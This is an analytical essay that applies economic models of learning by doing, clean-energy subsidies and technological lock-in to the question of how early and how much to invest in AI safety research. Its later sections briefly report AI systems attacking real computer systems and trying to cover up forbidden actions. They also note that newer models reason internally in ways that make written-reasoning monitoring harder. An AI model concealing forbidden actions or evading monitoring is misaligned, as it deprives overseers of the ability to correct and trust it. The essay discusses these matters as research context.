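Economists usually describe learning by doing with an experience curve, also known as Wright's law. It relates the cost of a unit to cumulative output, meaning everything the industry has produced so far:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

The constant a is the cost when cumulative output equals 1, and b determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.322, this factor is 0.8, so each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

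Suppose factories have made 1 million solar panels, the next one costs $100, and a fossil alternative that does the same job costs $50. The cost of a panel falls to $80 after 2 million panels, $64 after 4 million, $51 after 8 million and $50 after about 8.6 million. Until then, somebody has to pay the difference, which totals about $107 million. Ignoring interest, savings on later panels repay that sum by about the 22 millionth panel.

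If nobody buys panels for ten years, switching still costs $107 million. Delay postpones the benefits, but it makes switching more expensive only if the fossil alternative gets cheaper in the meantime. If the fossil alternative's cost drops to $40, the cost of switching doubles to about $220 million.

Fossil fuels have not improved in this way. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) find in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that coal, oil and gas cost about as much today as 140 years ago, after inflation. Better methods of finding and extracting them have only made up for the loss of the easiest deposits. Coal and gas power plants did become cheaper for part of the twentieth century, but fuel now makes up a growing share of the cost of their electricity. So in electricity, delay may widen the technology gap less than the standard model assumes.

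Companies have little reason to bear the early losses themselves, because much of the benefit seems to go to competitors. *Unconventional Industrial Policy in the US Residential Solar Industry*, a study of companies that install solar panels on American homes, attributes the vast majority of their cost reductions to knowledge that spread from other firms.

### Who paid for the early panels

Governments covered much of the extra cost of early solar power. Germany, and later Japan and others, guaranteed solar producers a price, known as a feed-in tariff, that was typically far above what other power plants received. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden 2022) shows that panel sales closely followed these tariffs. German sales fell after mid-2012 as the government lowered the tariff, even though panels were still getting cheaper. Japanese sales rose when the country introduced a tariff after the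 Fukushima nuclear accident.

From 2007, Chinese city governments offered solar panel makers subsidies, tax breaks and cheap land, at first mainly to supply foreign customers. When foreign demand weakened after the 2008 financial crisis, China's central and provincial governments began to pay for installations at home. Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues report in *Ray of Hope?* (2025) that panel prices fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019, while the world's installed capacity grew 173-fold. That works out to a price fall of about 28% for each doubling of capacity.

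Dugoua and Moscona put world solar capacity at 1 gigawatt (GW) in 2000 and between 1,600 and 1,900 GW in the mid-2020s. In 2025 the world added more than 500 GW, close to two-thirds of it in China, according to the summary of *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). The report gives the average cost of electricity as $44 per megawatt-hour from new solar plants and $33 from new onshore wind farms. More than 90% of large renewable projects in 2025 undercut the cheapest new fossil alternative.

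Battery prices fell in a similar way. Colin McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF reports that the average lithium-ion battery pack cost $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025. The 2025 average in China was $84.

None of this proves that the subsidies caused the price falls. Gerarden tested whether they did, using a model of competition among 15 manufacturers that supplied about 70% of the market for conventional panels. The model measures innovation by a panel's efficiency, the share of incoming sunlight that it turns into electricity. More efficient panels need less material for the same output, so they cost less to make, and a manufacturer that expects large sales has more reason to invest in improving efficiency.

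Gerarden estimates that the world would have installed 51% less solar capacity between 2010 and 2015 without subsidies to buyers, if manufacturers had innovated just as much. The estimated reduction is 78% when it includes the effect of a smaller market discouraging innovation. German subsidies also led manufacturers to innovate, and 86% of the extra capacity that resulted from that innovation was outside Germany.

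This is good evidence that early purchases lead to further purchases elsewhere, but it provides little evidence about learning by doing in the strict sense. Manufacturers in the model improve their panels by investing in them, and the subsidies make that investment profitable. Efficiency gains also explain only 3% to 32% of the fall in production costs. Gerarden lists cheaper inputs and subsidies to manufacturers among the other reasons for lower prices.

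Banares-Sanchez and colleagues studied solar manufacturers, using policy documents from 358 Chinese cities, 43 of which had adopted a solar subsidy by 2020. They compared each group of subsidised cities with a weighted mix of cities that never had a subsidy, chosen so that both had followed a similar path beforehand. After a city introduced a subsidy, its solar firms filed about 64% more patents, and the effect lasted at least 13 years. The result is similar when patents that later inventors cite count for more.

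Subsidies for production raised patenting most, especially when cities combined them with subsidies for innovation. Subsidies for installing panels had no clear effect on local patenting, probably because buyers could get their panels from other cities. This fits Gerarden's finding that most of the benefits of German subsidies arose outside Germany. Slides that Banares-Sanchez and colleagues presented in July 2026 also show more patenting in cities next to a subsidised one, so the subsidies did more than draw business away from neighbours.

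The most direct evidence of learning by doing comes from the content of the patents. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues used software to identify patents for better ways of making panels, rather than for new products or basic science. Production subsidies increased these patents too. Firms plausibly find more such improvements when they run more production lines, though some may have come from laboratories.

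In a model of the whole Chinese economy, the city subsidies account for about half of the fall in solar prices and bring Chinese citizens $1.65 of benefit for each dollar spent, excluding any climate benefit. Innovation subsidies give the best value, but this result depends heavily on the model because no city offered them without production subsidies.

### Time, research and scale

An experience curve can fit the data perfectly even if experience doesn't lower costs. As an industry grows, its costs could instead fall because companies do more research, factories get bigger or technology improves with time. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argues that data on costs and output can't in general separate learning from progress that would have happened anyway, and that the usual method overestimates learning.

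Suppose costs fall at a rate h each year regardless of how much anyone buys, and learning from production adds b × g, where g is the growth rate of cumulative output. Costs then fall at a total rate of h + b × g. An economist who attributes the whole decline to experience divides by g and estimates b as b + h/g, which is too high whenever h is above zero. Some of the correlation between output and cost also arises because cheaper panels sell better.

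Way and colleagues report that solar energy production grew by 44% a year over 30 years, while its cost fell by roughly 10% a year. At that pace, cumulative output doubles every 1.9 years and the cost falls by 18% with each doubling. Learning from production alone would explain these figures, and so would a cost that falls by 10% every year regardless of production. The two explanations lead to different predictions only when growth changes. If growth slowed to 10% a year, the cost would fall over the next decade by 24% if only learning from production mattered and by 65% if only time mattered.

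The difference is large for a government deciding whether to buy early. Suppose half of the apparent learning really comes from the passage of time, so each doubling lowers the cost by only about 10%. In the panel example, bringing the cost down to $50 through purchases alone would then take about $790 million instead of $107 million. A government that waited would see the same price in about 13 years without paying anything. Nordhaus warns that models with exaggerated learning rates will favour the wrong technologies.

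Way and colleagues accept part of the objection. They say experience goes together with things that cause costs to fall, such as effort and research, rather than directly causing the fall itself. Forecasts based on experience and forecasts based on time were about equally accurate when tested on past data. That is enough for predicting the price of solar power, but not for working out what a government's own purchases would achieve.

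Wartime production is a better test because military orders depend more on the fighting than on price. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) studied American military production in the Second World War and attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to time. Gerarden and Banares-Sanchez and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the effects of subsidies without an experience curve. Their results support the view that bigger markets and more production lower costs. But the wartime result suggests that government purchases lower costs by less than a simple experience curve predicts.

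### A forecast from 2022 and costs since

Way and colleagues used experience curves to estimate the cost of replacing fossil fuels worldwide. Earlier work had tested their method on 50 technologies by making about 6,000 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available at each date. The errors were about as large as the method had predicted.

The models that inform climate policy had done much worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Many modellers had assumed a minimum cost for solar power, and real costs repeatedly fell below it.

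In their "Fast Transition" scenario, the world stops using fossil fuels by around 2050. They forecast in 2022 that this would save about $12 trillion compared with keeping the existing energy system, at a discount rate of 1.4%, or $5 trillion at 5%. They estimated a roughly 80% chance that it would be cheaper, whatever the discount rate. These figures exclude all harm from warming.

The forecast is less useful for estimating the cost of delay. A "Slow Transition", finished by around 2070, saves less, mainly because the world keeps buying fossil fuels for decades. But the forecast has no scenario in which the world waits ten years and then switches quickly, which is what advocates of waiting usually propose. Way and colleagues also reached similar conclusions when they assumed costs fall with time alone. So the saving is a reason to use clean energy once it is cheap, whether or not early purchases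 make it cheap.

Battery prices have continued to fall quickly since 2022. Dardour and colleagues report that a large four-hour battery system cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, nearly 30% less than a year earlier and 95% less than in 2010. About a quarter of new large solar plants included storage, and the best sites that combine technologies can supply power around the clock for less than $85 per megawatt-hour.

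The average cost of solar electricity, by contrast, rose by 0.6% in 2024, according to IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), and Balkan Green Energy News (2026) reports that it stayed at $44 in 2025. World capacity grew by over a quarter that year, so an experience curve with a 20% learning rate would have predicted a fall of about 7%.

The cost of solar electricity was flat for two years, which is too short a period to refute a forecast that runs to 2070. Building a solar plant became more than 10% cheaper in 2024, but financing costs, the mix of countries where companies built and the amount of sunshine the plants received offset the savings. Way and colleagues forecast a cost of roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under the Fast Transition. If the cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, one more doubling would bring it to about $35, within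 that range.

But that doubling will take longer than earlier ones. At 500 GW a year, the world needs nearly five years to double its present capacity, so a 20% cost fall per doubling now means a fall of about 4% a year instead of 10%. IRENA also expects costs to fall more slowly up to 2035.

Some recent price cuts may not last. North American Clean Energy's *USD 480 Billion Fossil-Fuel Costs Avoided by Renewable Energy Boom in 2025* describes thin profit margins and equipment prices close to the cost of production, after a huge expansion of factories, especially in China. Investment in such factories has since halved. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the latest fall in battery prices to excess factory capacity and intense competition, as well as to a cheaper type of battery. An experience curve based on prices treats all of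 these cuts as learning, so its price forecasts could be too low if manufacturers' profits recover.

### Learning helps the technology that sells most

Learning by doing can also keep fossil technology ahead of clean technology. Donald extends the model of clean and dirty innovation so that a technology's productivity grows with production as well as with research. The technology with the larger market then improves faster, which makes its market even larger. Mathematically, this has the same effect as a higher elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy.

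If learning by doing had the same effect as raising the elasticity from 1.86 to 2.43, it would therefore bring back the lock-in that Donald's measured spillovers prevent. It would help clean technology only after policy or spillovers had made the clean market large enough, and it would then extend clean technology's lead.

The panel example has the same difficulty. When a panel costs $100 and the alternative costs $50, few people buy a panel without a subsidy, so the cost hardly falls. Learning by doing makes early support more valuable but doesn't remove the need for it.

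Donald's claim that learning widens the lead of fossil technologies may be too strong for fuels. In the extended model, a technology improves more through learning when its sales are larger relative to the others'. On an experience curve, cost reductions depend on the percentage growth in cumulative output, and a young industry can double its total far sooner than an old one like coal. Way and colleagues also find that experience has had no net effect on the price of fossil fuels. Engines may be different, since carmakers have kept improving them.

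Learning by doing can also favour one clean technology over another. *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020), by the US think tank ITIF, argues that China's subsidised expansion made standard solar panels much cheaper but undermined promising alternatives. *The Power of Industrial Policy* (Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz, 2025) finds in preliminary work that the extra Chinese competition reduced firms' patenting. The subsidies may therefore have increased patenting in Chinese cities while reducing it among competitors elsewhere.

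Researchers are still working on alternatives such as perovskites, but a new type of cell has to compete with a product whose price has already fallen by over 90%. A government that wants several options may therefore need to support early production of more than one.

### Why an expensive option can come first

Planners often rank emission cuts by cost per tonne and start with the cheapest. Learning by doing is one reason to depart from that order, because an expensive purchase today can make later ones cheaper. *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense* (Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte, 2018) gives a different reason. Clean power plants, railways and well-insulated buildings last for decades, and they cost more to build in a hurry than gradually.

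Suppose a country needs 200 clean power plants within 20 years. Builders can complete 10 a year for $100 million each, but at 20 a year they have to pay overtime and compete for scarce engineers, so each plant costs $200 million. Starting now costs $20 billion, while waiting ten years and then building 20 a year costs $40 billion. At a 4% discount rate, the present values are about $14 billion and $22 billion, so waiting is still more expensive. This example assumes that the technology is the same in both cases and that builders don't improve with experience.

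If the same country could replace all its light bulbs in one year, it could wait to do so, even if replacing them were the cheaper way to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide. In one comparison, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues conclude that it may be better to spend $25 per tonne avoided in a sector that needs a lot of expensive investment, such as public transport, than $15 per tonne in a sector that needs less.

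Learning by doing and slow construction call for different policies. A country that waits can still benefit from solar panels that others have made cheaper, but it can't import twenty years of work on its own buildings and railways. Learning by doing justifies a subsidy when the benefits go to competitors. Slow construction doesn't justify one by itself, because companies that expect a high carbon price in twenty years, and trust the government to impose it, already have a reason to start building early.

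## Whether AI safety and AI capabilities resemble clean and dirty technology

AI safety research is work to make AI systems reliably do what people intend without serious harm, while AI capabilities research is work to make them able to do more. The case for early clean research seems to carry over easily to AI safety, because capabilities research is the larger field, customers pay for its results, and each year of neglect might leave safety further behind.

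Whether the climate models support early work on AI safety depends on how safety relates to capability. Safer AI systems might compete with less safe ones for the same customers, as solar power competes with coal. Or every useful system might need both safety and capability, as a car needs both brakes and an engine. In the standard energy model, research can become locked in to one of two competing technologies, but when the technologies are needed together, it tends to move towards the one that lags.

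### How far behind safety research is

The climate argument starts from a technology gap, the ratio between the productivities of clean and dirty technology. AI safety has no comparable measure. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. People count computing power, papers and staff instead.

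Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the AI company tracks its use of computing power (compute). Safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure covers only one company and excludes compute used to serve customers. It may also understate the effort, since Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

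Outsiders would struggle to check such figures, because one experiment can serve both safety and capabilities. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose rules for separating capabilities work from everything else, and argue that companies could exploit loopholes in a basic version. The compute a company pledges is a less reliable guide than the compute it uses. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had at the time to a new safety team, but Fortune (2024) reported, citing about six people familiar with the team, that the company never delivered it.

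Publication-based estimates of safety's share of AI research vary widely. In 2024, Semafor reported a Georgetown University estimate of 2%. At three leading machine-learning conferences, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though software classified the papers by title and abstract. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) classified three companies' publications by title and found that safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. It counts a short blog post the same as a major paper, and Anthropic's fall may only mean that the company now publishes more about its products.

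Staff numbers are even less precise. About 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, roughly 300 of them on technical research, but such estimates rely on lists of organisations and miss people who work elsewhere. Training fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, but experienced researchers may still be scarce.

All this suggests that safety is a small but growing field, whereas clean research shrinks under lock-in. Only about 16% of the 2026 conference papers had a known link to a specialised safety organisation or funder, so dedicated funding probably doesn't explain most of the growth.

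### Whether safety research builds on itself

Premise 1 of the climate argument is that research builds on its own field's past. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, applies this to safety of every kind, including safety from nuclear war and engineered diseases. Scientists in the model work either on ideas that raise consumption or on ideas that reduce the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent collapse. In each field,

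new ideas per year = (scientists)^λ × (existing ideas)^φ

where φ (phi) is below 1. Suppose φ is 0.5 and one field has four times as many ideas as the other. With equal numbers of scientists, the larger field produces twice as many new ideas, but its stock grows only half as fast in percentage terms. The smaller field therefore catches up. In the 2012 energy model, by contrast, the same number of scientists raises productivity by the same percentage however advanced the field is, so equal effort leaves the gap unchanged.

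Gan makes an assumption closer to the energy model. For a given effort, each month of safety research cuts the danger by the same proportion, and the knowledge protects every later model too. In a scenario that uses risk judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a developer that put all its compute into safety would halve the danger every 2.9 months. In the same scenario, better models speed up capabilities research but not safety research. By the end, capabilities research is ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute.

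Both models assume that safety knowledge accumulates, but neither tests this. AI safety has no study like the one on the car industry, which compared firms' new patents with their old ones. Premise 1 is plausible for safety, but it also requires that lessons from today's AI models still apply to later ones.

### Safer and less safe systems as rivals

Premise 2 is that the two technologies are close substitutes. Researchers call the extra cost of making an AI system safe the alignment tax or safety tax. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to pay the tax and reducing it. Reducing it can mean making existing algorithms easier to align or advancing different algorithms that are already easier to align. Advancing different algorithms is the closest match to solar research, since it backs a rival to the leading technology.

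Applying the energy formulas to such a choice is an inference, not a published result. Suppose developers can build models that reason in plain language, which people can check, or models that reason in a form nobody can read, and that the readable kind is 20% less productive. With an elasticity of substitution of 3 and the 2012 model's other settings, research on readable models earns 74% as much as research on unreadable ones. With an elasticity of 10, it earns 26% as much. Many customers can easily switch AI suppliers, which suggests a high elasticity.

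The two kinds of model would also share chips, training data and much of their engineering, which could help the readable kind escape lock-in. By Donald's test, with an elasticity of 3, α at one third and Donald's estimate of diminishing returns, the readable kind escapes if each kind draws more than a third of its knowledge from the other. That seems likely for two AI designs. With an elasticity of 10, no amount of borrowing is enough to escape, and a large early push could make a lasting difference.

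So lock-in is a reasonable worry where a distinct, safer design exists and customers care only about performance, but it has little bearing on most current safety research. About 60% of the safety papers at the three conferences were about how models work internally, how to train them to follow human intentions, or how to make them resist attacks. Most of this work is aimed at understanding or improving the kinds of model that companies already sell.

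### Safety as an ingredient

A coding assistant that sometimes deletes its users' files will lose customers however capable it is, so safety and capability are complements in this case. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5 and capabilities are eight times as advanced as safety, safety research earns twice as much as capabilities research in the standard model. Neglecting safety makes it more rewarding to work on, as happens with energy-saving technology, so lock-in doesn't occur.

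Developers collect that reward only for preventing harm that their customers notice. Suppose a fix costs $2 million, saves customers $1 million and saves everybody else $20 million. A developer that charges customers the full $1 million they save still loses $1 million. Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, describes this as a gap between capability and safety, in which companies take the rewards and society bears the risks, and proposes tax credits for safety research. Competition adds to the problem. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models developers that divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete.

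Even customers who want AI to be both safe and capable may have to trade one for the other. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites research in which improving safety reduced accuracy.

Safety research that makes each new AI model less dangerous seems more like research on chimney filters than research on solar power. In the 2012 energy model, research on chimney filters needs a permanent subsidy, so the comparison supports funding safety research indefinitely more than it supports a large temporary push.

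Even if safety is an ingredient, there is a reason to act early. Neglected safety may go unnoticed until it leads to an irreversible disaster, whereas a factory owner who wastes energy sees higher bills and can respond the following year. But this argument depends on the harm being irreversible, and it would hold even if knowledge didn't accumulate.

### Spillovers in both directions

Premise 3, that the lagging field can borrow little from the leading one, looks weak for AI. Safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and they also use them as tools. OpenAI points out that some alignment research needs access to leading models and a lot of compute. According to Gan, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years earlier. Both companies have an interest in saying so, but the basic point is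 hard to dispute, since nobody can examine a behaviour that no existing model shows.

Safety work can also improve capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example of training a model to be more truthful, which can make it more capable in general and may bring dangerous systems closer. The paper recommends judging research by whether it improves the balance between safety and capabilities, and preferring work that has no general effect on capabilities.

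In online debates about AI safety, some people go further and argue that safety research can do harm by making a risky product safe enough to sell. Suppose a company will release a system once it estimates the risk of catastrophe at below 10%. Safety research lowers the risk from 15% to 8%, so the company releases the system, and the public faces an 8% risk instead of none. The company tolerates this risk because most of the harm would fall on others. The real risk may also be higher than 8%. If serious failures appear only in very powerful systems, fixing minor failures removes the warnings that would have kept the product off the market.

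The argument fails if the company would have released the system at 15% anyway, because the research then cuts the risk almost in half. It is also weaker if failures get worse gradually, since each improvement then prevents some harm. The value of the research also depends on who would otherwise do it. Companies will fix many faults in their products without outside help, so outsiders add more by working on theory that no company would pay for. But that theory could turn out to be the last thing needed to make a dangerous system marketable.

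Fuel-efficient engines pose a similar problem in energy. These spillovers also complicate regulation. Gan (2026) finds in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that a regulator can fix the division of compute in advance with little loss, unless safety work also advances capabilities.

### Faster technology or different technology

Premise 4 is that delay makes a later switch more expensive. In the 2012 energy model, part of the expense comes from taking scientists away from dirty research. AI developers can instead take compute from their customers. In Gan's scenario, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety cuts this to 51% without delaying any advance in capabilities, but customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period. These figures follow from Gan's input judgments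 and aren't forecasts.

Whether waiting makes safety harder to achieve also depends on how people respond as the danger grows. In Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly risk of catastrophe is

risk = constant × (consumption)^a × (safety)^(−b)

If a is 1 and b is 0.8, doubling both consumption and safety raises the risk by 15%. If the division of effort between the two stays fixed, the risk keeps rising as the economy grows.

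The best division shifts toward safety as people get richer, though, because extra consumption means less to them and survival means more. If a and b are both 1, the best share of workers in safety equals the yearly risk multiplied by the value of the future, measured in years of consumption. A risk of 0.1% and a future worth 100 years of consumption give a share of 10%, and a risk of 0.2% gives 20%. Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth*, the 2020 version, reports in its abstract that under moderate assumptions the risk rises and then falls as the economy grows. But these results describe what a representative person would choose, and companies that ignore harm to others would move effort into safety later, if at all.

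In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask instead how fast technology as a whole should develop. Technology can create existential risk, but can also reduce it by supplying solutions and by making society rich enough to pay for safety. In Aschenbrenner's earlier model, scientists can be directed towards consumption or safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version has a single level of technology, and society buys safety by giving up some consumption.

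One argument for faster progress is that standing still is dangerous if existing technology already carries some risk each year, because faster progress means fewer years at each dangerous level. But developing new technology may itself be risky, and more so when it is rushed. If, for example, the yearly danger from development rises with the square of the pace, doubling the pace quadruples the yearly danger and halves the number of years, so the total danger from development doubles for the same amount of progress.

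| Pace of technology | Risk from living with it | Risk from developing it | Total | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 78% |
| Twice as fast | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Four times as fast | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 78% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may well be high.

According to the 2024 version, the basic finding holds only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together, so it does not support speeding up AI capabilities alone. In one of its examples, dangerous technology accelerates while protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, and the chance of survival falls to zero. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* says that people worried about these risks mostly want a larger share of resources for safety at the same rate of growth. Aschenbrenner's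 directed model suits that aim better than the newer one.

### How much safety is worth

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares scenarios in which AI becomes able to do all human work and takes over decisions. The outcomes range from AI that serves human welfare and brings enormous wealth to human extinction. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity would spend heavily to prevent extinction even if the risk were low. If the planner couldn't remove the risk, it would often prefer not to build such AI.

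How much extinction risk is worth accepting depends on whether there is a limit to how good wealth can make life. Suppose life today has a value of 100 and no amount of wealth can raise it above 125. Even perfect abundance then justifies an extinction risk of at most 20%, because an 80% chance of 125 is worth 100. With no upper limit, a large enough gain in wealth could justify almost any risk. Growiec and Prettner find that the planner might then accept the risk, but would still pay a remarkable amount for safety. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites a separate estimate by the economist Charles Jones that it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert an AI catastrophe.

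Neither result depends on path dependence. Research can be very valuable and still cost less if done later. Growiec and Prettner give a separate reason for urgency, which is that people couldn't correct a badly aligned AI after it had taken over, so alignment research has to succeed before then. Missing that deadline would be worse than a gradual rise in cost.

### A safety tax that rises and falls

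In the energy model, the technology gap widens steadily as long as research stays in dirty technology. By contrast, Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, expects the safety tax to rise and then fall as AI advances. A companion post, *Safety tax functions* (2024), treats the tax as varying with a technology's capability.

Cotton-Barratt expects a low safety tax, at least for preventing existential catastrophe, while AI systems are about as good as people at research and strategy. Such systems would struggle to gain independent power, and the companies running them could watch for attempts. He expects the tax to be highest when systems are mildly or moderately superhuman. By the time systems far exceed human ability, researchers or earlier AI systems will probably have worked out much of the theory, and may know how to build minds that need little supervision.

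A hypothetical example shows why the middle period matters. Suppose safe development takes 5% of a company's resources at first, 40% at the peak and 10% afterwards, and competition prevents any company from devoting more than 20%. Companies could then develop AI safely early and late, but not at the peak. Earlier work could help by lowering the 40%, or by establishing an agreement that lets every company devote more than 20%.

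AI itself can change both numbers, whereas a better solar panel, as Cotton-Barratt points out, does little to help people do research or negotiate treaties. AI may do much of the later research on both safety and capabilities, so the tax will depend on which of them it speeds up more. Cotton-Barratt suspects that capabilities research will be easier to automate early, because progress in it is easier to measure. Safety research may also need judgement about questions that nobody can yet test. On the other hand, AI might help companies and governments coordinate, which would let them accept a higher tax.

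One commenter, Will Aldred, puts the chance that AI will acquire the needed judgement without special effort at 30% or 40%, even if AI does what its developers want. Cotton-Barratt replies that building safe systems requires AI to reason well about factual questions that experiments can't settle, but doesn't require it to settle the deepest questions in ethics. Researchers could train and test that reasoning on simpler problems whose answers they already know.

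Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident about where the peak lies. If there is one, the climate argument's way of measuring delay doesn't fit AI well. Losing a year long before the peak might do little harm if researchers can make it up in time, but losing a year just before it could matter far more than losing the same year in energy research. Cotton-Barratt still wants safety work on early systems to continue, because they pose the first real risk and nobody can deal with that risk later.

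## Whether early safety research keeps its value once AI does the research

In the 2012 energy model, an improvement to a solar panel lasts forever and every later improvement builds on it. AI safety researchers can't count on their work lasting this way, because companies release new AI models several times a year and a method that works on today's models may fail on the next ones. AI systems may also soon do most of the research, and they might then repeat in weeks work that now takes people years.

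### Knowledge that builds up and knowledge that wears out

Progress in a research field compounds when past work makes new work more productive. Later researchers build on published results, experienced people train newcomers, and tools written for one project speed up the next. Knowledge loses value when methods no longer apply to new systems, or when the people who understood them leave.

Suppose a field adds 10 units of knowledge a year, plus 10% of the stock it already has, and loses a fixed share of the old stock each year:

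next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 + 10% − loss) + 10

The table shows the stock 20 years from now if work starts immediately or ten years late.

| Yearly loss | Start now | Start in ten years | Gain from starting early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 331 | 126 | 205 |
| 20% | 88 | 65 | 23 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 24.8 | 0.2 |

With a 5% loss, the early decade's work keeps producing more knowledge than is lost, but with a 50% loss, the late starter catches up almost completely. Work in a field that loses knowledge this quickly can still be useful each year, but a head start has no lasting value.

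The car industry study assumed that patented knowledge loses 20% of its value each year. AI safety has no comparable figure, and the rate surely differs between kinds of knowledge. A finding about one model may be obsolete within months, but the researcher who made it can usually learn to study the next model.

### How interpretability has aged

Both processes appear in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into components and describing how these work together, which has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved from reverse-engineering models to more practical problems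 (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

One of Lindsey's reasons is that a different safety method is losing its value. The simplest way to monitor a model is to read what it writes, including any reasoning before its answer. But newer models can do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Research on reading this text can therefore lose value as models change, even if it was sound.

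That change makes interpretability more valuable, because it gives researchers a way to inspect reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Lindsey's team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. So the team's original goal has lost priority, but much of its expertise seems to have carried over to work that nobody could have specified at the start.

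Results can also build on one another, as the J-lens shows on a small scale. The team introduced this technique in 2026 to read out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. A later version, the R-lens, improved the calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combined that improvement with their own, which mostly filters out the data that give poor readings. Their J++ lens, which they describe as preliminary work, can directly replace the original and picks up more of the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It builds on the J-lens, even though the original became outdated within months.

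### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. It may turn out that another part of AI mattered more, that regulation would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness. Because of it, specific research done early could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later.

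Some other work is also more valuable when done early. Course setting, Ord's term for redirecting effort, is better done soon if many people are preparing for the wrong problem. Self-improvement, such as training or a better-run organisation, brings benefits for longer if it comes first. Growth means using effort now to gain more money or people later, and Ord suggests that an early hour spent recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Ord thinks early effort on growth or course setting could plausibly be worth ten times as much as later effort.

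Ord also considers research that has to be done in stages, each finished before the next can begin. This is a reason to start some specific research early, but it is the reason Ord is least certain about, since examples from business suggest a head start of a couple of years at most. Early research can also show whether a risk is credible and attract academics to the field.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, adds that we don't know when each risk will arrive, which favours earlier work, other things being equal. If there is a 30% chance that a danger arrives within ten years, work planned for the end of that period has a 30% chance of coming too late. That risk justifies early work that loses a fifth of its value through nearsightedness, but not work that loses nine-tenths.

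When Ord wrote in 2014, surveyed experts expected roughly human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, which seemed to leave 25 to 35 years to prepare. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes 95 times as large in 25 years, but only 1.7 times as large in three. Nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing which work will be useful, also matters less when researchers can already study systems similar to the ones they worry about. If very advanced AI is only a few years away, Ord's reasoning favours direct safety research much more than it did in 2014.

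### When to spend computing power on safety

Gan's 2026 models look at a much shorter period. Over 18 months, AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing the best human experts in every field. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan describes a company that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. The model has three main equations:

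pace of capability = productivity × √(compute for capabilities research)

monthly gain in safety knowledge = 0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)]

danger per month = (h + k × pace of capability) × e^(−safety knowledge)

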